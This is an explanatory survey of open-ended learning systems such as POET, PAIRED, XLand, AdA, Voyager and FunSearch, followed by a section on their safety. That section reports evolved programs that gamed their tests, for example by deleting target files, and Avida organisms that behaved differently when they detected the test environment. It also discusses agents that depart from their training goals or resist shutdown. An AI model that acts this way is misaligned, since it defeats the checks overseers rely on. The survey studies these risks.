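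With no list of settings to compare, the program needed another way to tell whether a course was new. Wang and colleagues based the new measure on how the walkers rank. The program runs all current and archived walkers on the course, clips their scores to a lower and an upper limit, and converts their ranks into numbers from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose three walkers rank A, B, C on flat ground, with C last because it walks with one leg raised. Their numbers are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If a bumpy course produces the same order, its distance from the flat course is zero, however different it looks. On a course with high stumps, C's raised leg may become an advantage. If the order changes to C, A, B, the numbers for A, B and C are 0, −0.5 and 0.5, and the distance from the flat course is about 1.2. The measure uses no information about obstacles, so it could work for other kinds of task. On the original courses,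 it produced the same range of difficulty as the hand-designed measure but needed about 82% more computation.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a measure of whether a run is still producing anything new, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When it appears, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far in the run, including those in the archive.
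- The system later solves it.

In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds because the system had run out of new combinations of obstacles. In Enhanced POET, growth slowed somewhat after 30,000 rounds, but the count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to solve, and not to a shortage of new ones.

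ANNECS is a better measure than a simple count of new courses because it excludes impossible and trivial ones. But it depends on how narrow the walkers' skills are. Enhanced POET's walkers tended to specialise in particular terrain, and a course that a hundred specialists cannot complete might be easy for one walker with broader skills. The count could therefore rise partly because the walkers do not generalise.

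The controls gave much the same result as before. Wang and colleagues divided five runs into early, middle and late parts and chose the course with the lowest starting score from each part, 15 in all. They trained walkers directly on these courses, using both evolution strategies and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and also with a curriculum that gradually raised the landscape from flat to full height. With the same amount of computation as POET, these methods could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on middle and late ones, so the earlier failures were not specific to one training algorithm.

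### Regret and PAIRED

POET relies on thresholds, such as the scores of 50 and 300, that people must choose for each domain. It also creates and tests many courses that it then discards. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a rule that would adjust the difficulty automatically. They named the general problem unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies an environment with some settings open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program chooses the settings to suit what the agent can currently do.

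The simplest approach is to place walls at random, but the result seldom resembles a maze. Another is to train a generator, a program that builds environments, and reward it when the agent does badly. The generator can earn that reward most easily by walling off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from an impossible maze.

Dennis and colleagues instead reward the generator for the agent's regret, which is the best achievable return minus the return the agent actually gets. Return means total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. If $U^{\theta}(\pi)$ is the return of an agent with policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) in an environment with settings $\theta$, then

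$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} U^{\theta}(\pi') - U^{\theta}(\pi)$$

Suppose that an agent earns up to 1 point for reaching a goal, and less if it takes longer. It has learned to cross an open room but usually gets lost when there are walls. The numbers might look like this:

| Environment | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
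| Room with one wall | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that minimises the agent's return would choose the walled-off goal. One that maximises regret would choose the room with one wall. Regret is zero for the walled-off goal, because no agent could do better, and zero in the open room, because the agent is already as good as possible. Once the agent can handle the room with one wall, its regret there falls to zero and the long maze becomes the best choice. The rule therefore tends to produce a curriculum that begins with the easiest task the agent fails. This order depends on the bonus for speed, which makes the best achievable return higher in easier environments.

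The same idea can guide the choice between policies. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, policy A earns 0 in both of two environments, while policy B earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. Someone who cares only about the worst outcome would choose A to avoid losing one point. But A's greatest regret is 100 and B's is 1, so minimizing the greatest regret means choosing B.

Nobody knows the best achievable return in a new maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), calls this agent the antagonist and the agent being trained for later use the protagonist. The generator places the starting point, the goal and the walls. Both agents then attempt the maze several times, and the program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. The generator and the antagonist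 receive this difference as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if all three reach an equilibrium, and the generator and antagonist respond to the protagonist as well as any pair could, the protagonist's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. But training may never reach that point. The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist's skill, so a solvable maze that is too hard for both agents gives the generator zero reward, the same as an impossible maze.

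The trained agents then faced mazes designed by people, which they had not seen before. In the two hardest, PAIRED's agents did best but still failed most trials, reaching the goal in 40% and 18%. Agents whose generator only tried to make them fail reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random layouts never did. Dennis and colleagues used an approximation of POET, because much of the original is specific to the walking task. The approximation replaced POET's transfer system with populations of agents and generators.

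They also saw a possible safety benefit. Many AI risks arise when a system meets a situation its designer had not considered, and a program that searches for difficult environments might find such situations before the system is in use.

### XLand

POET's walkers only had to move forward, and PAIRED's maze agents only had to reach a goal. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wanted a single agent that could play many kinds of game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a task consists of a landscape with objects in it, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players.

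A program assembles the goals from simple conditions, such as holding a yellow sphere or being near a black cube. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is not to be seen. There are about 200 conditions, and a goal can offer up to three alternative sets of three conditions, which allows more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games. There are also more than $10^{16}$ possible landscapes of nine by nine tiles.

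Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to be useful, so the program filters them. The agent and a control policy, which acts at random, each play a proposed task ten times. The program uses the task for training only if it passes three tests:

- The agent rarely gets a high score, so it has something left to learn.
- The agent usually does better than the control policy, so its actions make a difference.
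- The control policy does badly, so the task requires some skill.

This program adjusts its thresholds during training, whereas POET's were fixed. It trains several agents at once, each with its own thresholds. When an agent falls behind, the program replaces it with a copy of a better one and slightly changes the copy's thresholds.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The first two generations earned reward for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, and so on, which encouraged them to explore. Both this reward scheme and the task filter were important. With the full method, the agent earned at least some reward in 84% of the test tasks after 16 billion steps. Without either, it learned nothing useful.

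The final agent participated in 95% of the test tasks, including every one that people could solve, but participating required only a single moment of reward. None of these tasks had appeared in its training. The agent also played hide and seek and capture the flag reasonably well, although Stooke and colleagues had kept both games out of the training set. When it had no ready solution, it often moved objects around until it detected that it had reached its goal. On 42 hand-written tasks, it earned an average of 585 out of a possible 900 points. That is at least 65% of a perfect player's score, because some tasks do not allow the full 900.

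### AdA

The XLand agent had to do its best on the first attempt. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained a successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent), to improve over several attempts. They added rules to XLand that turn certain objects into others when they meet, and hid some of these rules from the player. In one task, the player has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. Bringing one pair of objects together produces the cube, but another pair vanishes, which can make the task impossible. The task resets after each attempt, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can experiment in one attempt and use what it learned in the next.

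These rules allow at least $10^{40}$ tasks. Bauer and colleagues generated a pool of 25 billion before training, by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. They compared three ways of choosing tasks from the pool:

- The program chooses tasks at random.
- It compares AdA with a player that does nothing, in much the same way as the XLand filter, and keeps tasks from which AdA seems able to learn.
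- It keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and trains AdA only on those. A new task enters the archive if its estimate is higher than the lowest one there. This method, prioritised level replay, needs no antagonist, because it can estimate regret from errors in AdA's own predictions.

Both selective methods did much better than choosing tasks at random, and the regret-based one did best, particularly when AdA had many attempts. The selected tasks became more complex during training, although neither method rewarded complexity.

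Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks, and more attempts raised its score on over 80% of them. They also gave 30 hand-written tasks to AdA and to 100 people, who had first practised on 23 other tasks. AdA improved at least as quickly as the people on most tasks, although the people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they measure only how well AdA generalises within XLand. AdA could not solve one of the hand-written tasks that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Tool use of this kind is extremely rare in XLand.

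The evidence that AdA eventually stopped producing anything new is weaker than later accounts suggest. Hughes and colleagues state that its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because of limits in the variety of tasks and the size of the network. Under their formal definition, AdA is therefore open-ended only for a limited time. They give no measurements to support this, and Bauer and colleagues did not measure novelty. Bauer and colleagues report that training took about five weeks, one for a smaller network that first served as AdA's teacher and four for AdA itself, and that AdA "had not reached convergence" at the end. In their experiments with networks of different sizes, improvement had slowed for every size but not stopped, which is a weaker finding than a plateau in novelty. Several people, including Edward Hughes, worked on both papers, so the later statement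 may draw on unpublished results.

### The limit of a fixed task space

All these systems generate tasks, but only within a space that people have defined. This table shows what the designers fixed in each case, and whether progress levelled off:

| System | Fixed by the designers | Varied by the system | Did progress level off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | the walker's body, the scoring, the types of obstacle and their maximum sizes | obstacle settings | yes, after about 20,000 rounds |
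| Enhanced POET | the walker's body and the scoring | the shape of the ground | it slowed, but had not stopped after 60,000 rounds |
| PAIRED (mazes) | the grid and the goal of reaching a target | positions of the start, target and walls | not reported |
| XLand | about 200 conditions, the types of object and the landscape tiles | landscapes, goals and opponents | not reported |
| AdA | types of object and rule, and a pool of 25 billion tasks | which tasks to use | it slowed, but training had not converged after about five weeks |

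Only the original POET clearly ran out of new tasks. The others have not clearly done so, but it is reasonable to predict that they will reach a limit, and some of their designers agree. Wang and colleagues expect that even Enhanced POET will eventually run out of new courses that its walker could physically cross, and they attribute this to the domain, not the algorithm. Stooke and colleagues describe their process as potentially open-ended but limited by what the environment can express and by the agent's network.

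It is hard to predict when this will happen from the size of a task space. No agent could play $10^{37}$ games, but one that has learned to find, carry and guard objects may need no new skills for most of the others. Banzhaf and colleagues would call such games only variation. More tasks of the same kind help up to a point. Bauer and colleagues found that AdA did better with 25 billion tasks than with 200 million, and that larger networks gained more from the bigger pool. But when the tasks were too simple, enlarging the network helped less.

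Researchers can enlarge the space of possible tasks by hand. Wang and colleagues suggested letting POET change the walker's body and the reward as well as the course, and Bauer and colleagues suggested adding more agents, since other learners keep changing the problem. But someone still has to design the format for new bodies and rewards, and agents that compete or cooperate in XLand can only do what its physics and rules allow. Later projects tried to remove these limits with language models that write new tasks as text or code, and with world models, which are neural networks that simulate an environment.

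## 2020: the first analysis of safety in open-ended search

POET posed little danger because it could produce only simulated walkers and obstacle courses. Two of its designers, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman, expected later systems to design AI for the real world, where surprises could do harm. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether people could control what such systems produce. Much of the evidence then available came from evolutionary algorithms, which had surprised their programmers for decades.

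### Evolved programs that exploited their tests

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts of these surprises. Many are cases of specification gaming, in which a program scores well on the stated measure without doing what its designer intended.

GenProg, for example, repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code and favours versions that pass more tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a target stored in text files. One version deleted the files, and it and other versions then received perfect scores.

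Charles Ofria wanted to use Avida to study how organisms cope with frequent mutations, so he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, which let them pass the test while copying quickly everywhere else.

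Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

Quality diversity produced a similar surprise. Researchers had used MAP-Elites to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to only push the box. But MAP-Elites found movements that forced the fingers open by striking the box, so the arm could grasp it again.

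These accounts do not show how common such behaviour is, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions. Many also come from directed search with a flawed score, which the researchers could correct once they noticed the problem. Ofria's case is more worrying because his test, which was meant to remove fast copiers, favoured those that were fast only outside the test.

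### AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed using search to create general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. Most researchers, he argued, were inventing the components of intelligence one by one and assuming that someone would later combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn as much as possible automatically. It would have to do three things:

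- design the structure of neural networks
- design the algorithms by which those networks learn
- generate the environments in which they learn

Clune considered the last of these the hardest and least studied, and POET was his group's first step towards it.

Clune gave two main reasons to expect this approach to work. First, learned solutions had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning, as in computer vision, where researchers once specified by hand which edges and textures a program should look for. Second, biological evolution had produced general intelligence from a simple algorithm, although it needed an enormous amount of computation. Clune thought an AI-generating algorithm was more likely than the manual approach to produce general AI first, but he was very uncertain. Such an algorithm would not have to be open-ended, since it could stop once it had produced general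 AI.

Clune also thought this approach was more dangerous than building AI by hand. Someone might succeed suddenly by combining the right ingredients with enough computation, and might realise it only afterwards. Clune considered this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand. The resulting AI would also be less likely to share human values. If researchers copied the competition found in nature, the AI might be violent or deceptive because those traits had helped it survive in its simulated world. Some groups might choose this method anyway if they thought it was faster. People would also probably understand the result less well than a machine they had built piece by piece, although Clune conceded that ordinary neural networks were already very hard to understand.

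Clune published the proposal despite these concerns. He believed that technology generally does more good than harm, though he allowed that AI could be an exception. He also thought that society would be better prepared if it knew about the risks, and that if this was the fastest route to general AI, someone would take it anyway. He acknowledged that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision. His warnings, like his case for the approach, rested on analogy with evolution, because nobody had yet tried to combine all three parts.

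### Three levels of incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues believed they were the first to examine how open-ended search bears on AI safety. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) had already connected the wider field of evolutionary algorithms with AI safety, and suggested that research on quality diversity and open-ended evolution might help solve safety problems. Ecoffet and colleagues focused on the problems that open-ended search might cause. They adapted earlier work on AI safety to distinguish three levels, which the table applies to an ordinary image classifier and to human evolution.

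| Level | Meaning | Image classifier | Human evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | what the designer wants, including that the system does no harm | correct labels | beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | what the search rewards | accuracy on example images | survival and reproduction |
| Agent incentives | what the resulting agents pursue | none, as it is not an agent | food, sex, knowledge, justice and much else |

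Evolution has no designer, so Ecoffet and colleagues assumed an ideal objective for it. They chose this objective because some researchers hope to produce beneficial general AI by a similar process.

Problems can arise between any two levels. In directed search, the explicit incentives are usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, a designer who wants correct labels rewards correct labels. The translation may be faulty, as GenProg's tests were, but it is still an attempt to describe the desired result. In open-ended search, the explicit incentives are more like a guess about which conditions will lead to the desired result, such as rewarding survival and reproduction in the hope of getting intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funding, and so influences what others produce without specifying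 it.

The agents may also come to pursue something other than what the search rewarded. Evolution gave people desires, such as those for food and sex, that tended to help their ancestors reproduce. These desires can stop having that effect when circumstances change. In rich countries, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation, and birth control allows people to have sex without reproducing. An AI agent that learned its goals in a simulated world could likewise behave badly in a different one. It might also be hard to tell what the agent was pursuing, or whether it would object to being switched off.

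Rohin Shah, who summarised the argument in *Alignment Newsletter* #115, doubted that open-ended search raises new kinds of problem. He expected the necessary safety work to be very similar to that for general AI produced by reinforcement learning, only harder. The three levels support this view, because they apply to any agent that learns. Indirect incentives are not unique to open-ended search either, since developers also train language models to predict text so that they gain other abilities.

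Designers may find it harder to correct mistakes in open-ended systems than in GenProg. Researchers could fix GenProg's tests and see at once whether the new ones worked, but a small change to an open-ended system's initial conditions may have effects that nobody can predict, because each new artifact alters what can appear next. Ecoffet and colleagues thought such systems might still have regularities that designers could use, but they did not know of any reliable ones.

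### Should agents depart from their training incentives?

Ecoffet and colleagues suggested that some departure from an agent's explicit incentives may be desirable, although a common aim in AI safety is to make an agent pursue exactly what its designers intend. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but they used it to question their own desires and pursue other aims. A society that cared only about maximising reproduction would eliminate art, love, justice and intellectual curiosity wherever they were inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans stopped following the incentives under which they evolved.

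This argument reverses a well-known example in AI safety, the paperclip maximiser. This is an imagined superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it converts all available resources into them. It illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence and its goals are independent, so that a very intelligent agent could pursue a trivial goal. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that such a machine seems possible. But the danger comes from its never departing from its goal, and a machine that could recognise that paperclips are trivial, and cared, would be less dangerous in this respect.

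But an agent free to abandon its training incentives may abandon human interests too. If intelligence and goals are independent, nothing guarantees that the new goals will be better than the old ones. The evolution case also seems reassuring partly because the humans judging it are the agents that departed from their incentives, and they approve of the result. With AI, humans would be the designers, and would have to live with goals that the agents had chosen.

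Ecoffet and colleagues assume that evolution was supposed to produce beneficial intelligence, so human departures from reproduction count as progress towards that objective. If the objective had been to spread human genes, birth control would count as a failure. The example therefore shows that agents can depart from poor incentives in ways they themselves value, but not that a designer would value the result.

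Ecoffet and colleagues recognised that safety may depend on whether the agents respect the moral worth of humans. They raised the possibility of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. If it is correct, intelligent agents may be more likely to reach the same moral conclusions as people. But philosophers disagree about moral realism, and an agent could know what is right without caring about it.

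### Evidence from breeding and ecology

To judge whether people can steer open-ended processes, Ecoffet and colleagues looked at attempts to influence biological evolution. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Other interventions went badly. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

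Fox breeders could observe tameness directly, and they chose the parents of every generation. This was directed search that started from a product of open-ended evolution. The toads and bees, by contrast, entered ecosystems where nobody controlled what happened next. The fox breeding therefore suggests that people may be able to reshape an agent after an open-ended search has produced it, provided they can contain it and measure the trait they want. It does not show that anyone can steer the search itself. Ofria's organisms show that selecting on a test result can go wrong if the agents behave differently outside the test.

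### The proposed experiments and later results

Ecoffet and colleagues made few firm recommendations because they thought the existing evidence was inconclusive. Instead, they proposed experiments on small systems, to be run before any open-ended system became powerful enough to be dangerous. Researchers have since run experiments similar to several of these, mostly for reasons other than the safety of open-ended search.

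**Forked runs.** To measure how predictable a search is, a researcher would run it for a while, copy its state into several independent runs with different random numbers, and see how far they diverge. Biologists had already done this with frozen bacteria, and some artificial life researchers with digital organisms. In a recent example, *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) evolved 1,000 populations of programs to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only three found a perfect solution within 200 generations. They restarted each of these three 100 times from every generation before its solution appeared, for a total of nearly 37,000 runs.

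In one population, the share of restarted runs that succeeded jumped from 1% to 40% at generation 39. The best program's score stayed at 75%, and the perfect solution did not appear until generation 75. In another population, the share rose from 5% to 62% while the best score rose from 75% to 76%. If the outcome had been a dangerous ability, someone watching only the scores would have had little or no warning that it had become likely.

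But restarting runs cannot provide that warning in time either. Ferguson and Lalejini note that it takes longer than letting the original run finish and reveals little about an outcome that has never occurred. They studied directed search, which has a fixed problem and a score. No published experiment seems to have forked POET or a similar system to study its safety.

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested comparing separate runs from the start. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) did this with 96 runs in which a language model evolved programs to fight one another in the game Core War. The programs' behaviour became somewhat more alike across runs, but their code did not. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had language models change a program 300 times in a row without selection, and most runs kept returning to a small number of programs. Such outcomes are easier to predict, but a search that keeps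 returning to the same programs is not open-ended.

The "forbidden niches" benchmark would test whether a search can find good solutions in some cells of a MAP-Elites grid without ever finding them in others. In a simpler version, novelty search would have to discover as many behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. The requirement is strict because a search normally learns that something is harmful by testing it.

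Paolo, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Safe Shooting*, tested a related idea on a simulated arm with two segments. The arm earned more reward the higher it raised its tip, but heights above a certain limit counted as unsafe. Before each movement, a planner based on MAP-Elites tried out possible policies in a learned model of the arm. The results show the cost of safety as well as the benefit:

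| Planner | Share of time in the unsafe zone | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAP-Elites | 25.6% | 2.12 |
| Safe MAP-Elites | 1.1% | 1.64 |
| Pareto Safe MAP-Elites | 1.4% | 1.65 |

Neither safe version reached zero, and both did worse early in training, when the learned model was based on less data. Paolo and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model can easily lead the agent into unsafe states.

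*Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022) comes closer to the version with walls. Its method predicts what each new gait will do, and a six-legged robot tries only the gaits predicted to be safe and useful. In all these experiments, people could say in advance what was unsafe. That is much harder when a system invents kinds of artifact that nobody has thought of.

Ecoffet and colleagues expected many near-term failures to occur when agents moved from simulation to the real world. Because testing on real robots is slow, they proposed training agents in one simulator and testing them in a more accurate one. For POET, researchers could change the physical constants or rebuild the obstacle courses with more realistic physics. *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020) moved ordinary reinforcement learning agents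 between simulators and found that the agents often performed well in some environments. Success depended on the environment and task, not on the learning algorithm. Nobody seems to have published the same test for POET.

Another option is to search without a simulator. Ecoffet and colleagues had considered open-ended search in the real world too expensive to be practical. In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Janmohamed and colleagues (2023) trained a real four-legged robot for two hours, without supervision, to move in many different ways. Whenever it left a safe zone, a recovery policy brought it back. This avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but it works only when the search is practical to run on a robot and mistakes do little harm.

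**Human guidance.** Ecoffet and colleagues also wanted people to influence the search while it was running, by choosing what to breed from or stopping a harmful agent. Because human attention is limited, they suggested training a model of people's preferences to make some of these decisions. *OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting. Similarly, feedback from people or another AI could update that judgement and make the system less likely to choose dangerous tasks, but it was still unclear how well this would work.

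## From 2022: language models as inventors and judges of the interesting

Systems that generate their own tasks can produce trivial variations forever. Filters for difficulty, such as POET's and XLand's, do not prevent this, because a trivial task can be as easy to learn from as an important one. *OMNI* gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly different patterns. Each pattern is new and the agent can learn it, so a search that rewards learnable novelty will keep rewarding new patterns. Researchers had proposed many formulas for what makes a task interesting, but searches that maximised them often scored well without producing anything interesting.

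Language models made it possible to search for interesting results without a formula for what counts as interesting. Their training text includes many remarks about what people find exciting or dull, and many examples of programmers improving code. A search can therefore use a language model to propose changes that are likely to be meaningful and to judge which results are worth pursuing.

### Proposing changes to programs

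Evolutionary algorithms that work on computer programs normally change the code at random. Most changes break the program, and an improvement that needs several changes at once almost never happens. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaced random mutation with a language model trained on edits from GitHub, a website where programmers store successive versions of their code. Each edit comes with a short message describing its purpose. Given a program and a message, the model predicts the edit a programmer would make.

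A first test introduced up to five bugs into a correct function that reports whether the sum of four bits is odd. Four of the bugs were misspelt variable names and the fifth was a wrong number. Each method had to fix all the bugs in a single mutation. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five, whereas the language model could still fix them. The test suits the model, since programmers often correct misspelt names, but it shows that the model can make several related changes together.

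The main experiment evolved Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots out of weights and springs. The language model had never seen this kind of robot in training. Lehman and colleagues used MAP-Elites to sort the robots by height, width and mass into a grid of 1,728 cells. Each run began with one crude hand-written robot and tested about a million mutations. Most runs filled nearly the whole grid, and together they produced hundreds of thousands of working programs. The search improved greatly after the group trained the model further on the edits that MAP-Elites had accepted.

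Lehman and colleagues also proposed that earlier systems, including Enhanced POET, slow down because an artificial world runs out of possibilities unless its inhabitants can add lasting inventions to it. Each invention can make another useful, as the door did for the key and the key for the lock pick. They trained a language model on the evolved robots as a first step towards agents that invent things to suit their surroundings, but the robots did not yet change one another's surroundings.

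Researchers are still refining this use of language models. *ELMER* (2026), for example, trains a model to make weaker or stronger mutations on request.

### Judging which tasks are interesting

*OMNI*, co-written by Lehman, Stanley and Clune, uses a language model as the judge. The system first estimates learning progress, which is how much an agent's success rate on each task has recently changed. It then prompts the language model with a description of the agent's current skills to predict which of the other tasks people would find interesting. If the model labels a task boring, the system multiplies the task's chance of selection by 0.001.

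The main test took place in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, with 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. If the agent were making equal progress on all 105 possible tasks, a system based only on learning progress would spend 86% of its training on boring tasks. Adding the model's judgements would reduce that share to 0.6% if they were all correct.

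The table shows how many tasks the agent learned, which here means succeeding at least 20% of the time.

| How the system chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 of 15 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 of 15 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 of 15 |

Ignoring boring tasks even helped the agent learn more of them, presumably because an agent that can make a pickaxe can also collect wood repeatedly. The language model did almost as well as a perfect judge that knew which tasks the researchers had labelled interesting. However, these labels made the judgement easy, because most boring tasks were plain repetitions. Tests with synonyms and combinations of tasks gave similar results, but the researchers had again chosen which kinds of task counted as boring.

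A third environment, a simulated kitchen, had no fixed list of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two when the system added random tasks and selected among them by learning progress. Many of the random tasks were long strings of unrelated actions, so this result shows the value of proposing sensible tasks more than the value of judging finely between them.

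### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, used GPT-4 in both roles to explore Minecraft, which sets players no final goal. Their agent, Voyager, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the agent's surroundings, its possessions, and lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. It proposes a next task, under a standing instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible without attempting anything too hard.
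2. GPT-4 writes a program to carry out the task. To help it, the system retrieves the five most relevant programs from a library of skills that the agent has already learned.
3. The program runs in the game. GPT-4 receives any error messages and feedback, for instance that the agent needs two more planks, and revises the program.
4. A separate instance of GPT-4 checks whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to change.
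5. A successful program joins the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

GPT-4's own parameters never change. Everything that Voyager learns is in its library and its record of tasks.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. The next table gives the average number of rounds, over three runs, before each agent first made tools of each material. AutoGPT is a program that uses a language model to split a goal into smaller ones.

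| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Two further agents never made even a wooden tool. These comparisons somewhat favor Voyager, because the other agents were designed for text tasks and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them. Tests that removed parts of Voyager are more informative. Replacing GPT-4's proposed tasks with random ones reduced the number of items found by 93%, and removing the self-check reduced it by 73%. Without the library, progress tended to level off later in the run.

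The library also helped in a new world, where the agent started with nothing and had to make four items it had not made before. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts. Without the library it succeeded in 11 but took longer, and AutoGPT succeeded in none. When Wang and colleagues gave AutoGPT the library, it succeeded in four attempts.

GPT-4 made errors in both roles. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, and its self-check sometimes missed a success. More importantly for open-endedness, Voyager's discoveries were new to the agent but not to Minecraft players. People have written a great deal about the game, and Wang and colleagues deliberately drew on what GPT-4 had learned from the internet.

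### FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, by contrast, found something that mathematicians did not know. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of points, no three in a line, in a grid with three positions along each of $n$ dimensions. Lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, which is too many to try every combination.

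FunSearch evolves a program that builds the set:

1. People write a scoring program and a skeleton. For cap sets, the skeleton adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. Only the function that assigns the priorities evolves.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring short ones with high scores, and shows them to a language model in order of score. The model writes the next version.
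3. FunSearch runs the new version, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score.
4. To keep the programs diverse, FunSearch evolves several separate populations. Every four hours it deletes the worse half and restarts each of them from one of the best programs in a surviving population.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs found it. The language model wrote about a million programs for these results.

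Mathematicians also study how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. If $c_n$ is its size in $n$ dimensions, the growth rate is the least upper bound of $c_n^{1/n}$ over all $n$. FunSearch helped raise the proven lower bound on this rate from 2.2180 to 2.2202, while the proven upper bound was 2.756. People also contributed by noticing a symmetry in one of the evolved programs and restricting the search to symmetric solutions, which allowed it to reach higher dimensions.

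Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied programs with an occasional good idea. The model does not need to be right often, because the scorer rejects the rest. But relying on a scorer makes FunSearch a directed search, since people must choose the problem and write a scorer that detects small improvements. No such scorer exists for interestingness.

### Writing and generating new worlds

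People had built the worlds for the tasks in Crafter, the kitchen and Minecraft. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had language models write the worlds too. The system keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have solved or failed. It shows a language model a few similar tasks from the archive, and the model describes a new one in words. A model then writes Python code for the objects, their movements, the reward and a test of success. Another call to a model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. If the task passes, a simulated robot trains on it by reinforcement learning, starting from the skills it learned on a related task. If the robot fails, the system can make the task easier.

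In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and the system then combined the two. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms left out the box. Robots in this run solved 16 tasks and failed six, and the system rejected one as uninteresting. In a longer run of 200 rounds, Faldor and colleagues skipped training and assumed the robot solved every task. The starting tasks contained no moving objects, but the system invented tasks with levers, buttons and moving obstacles.

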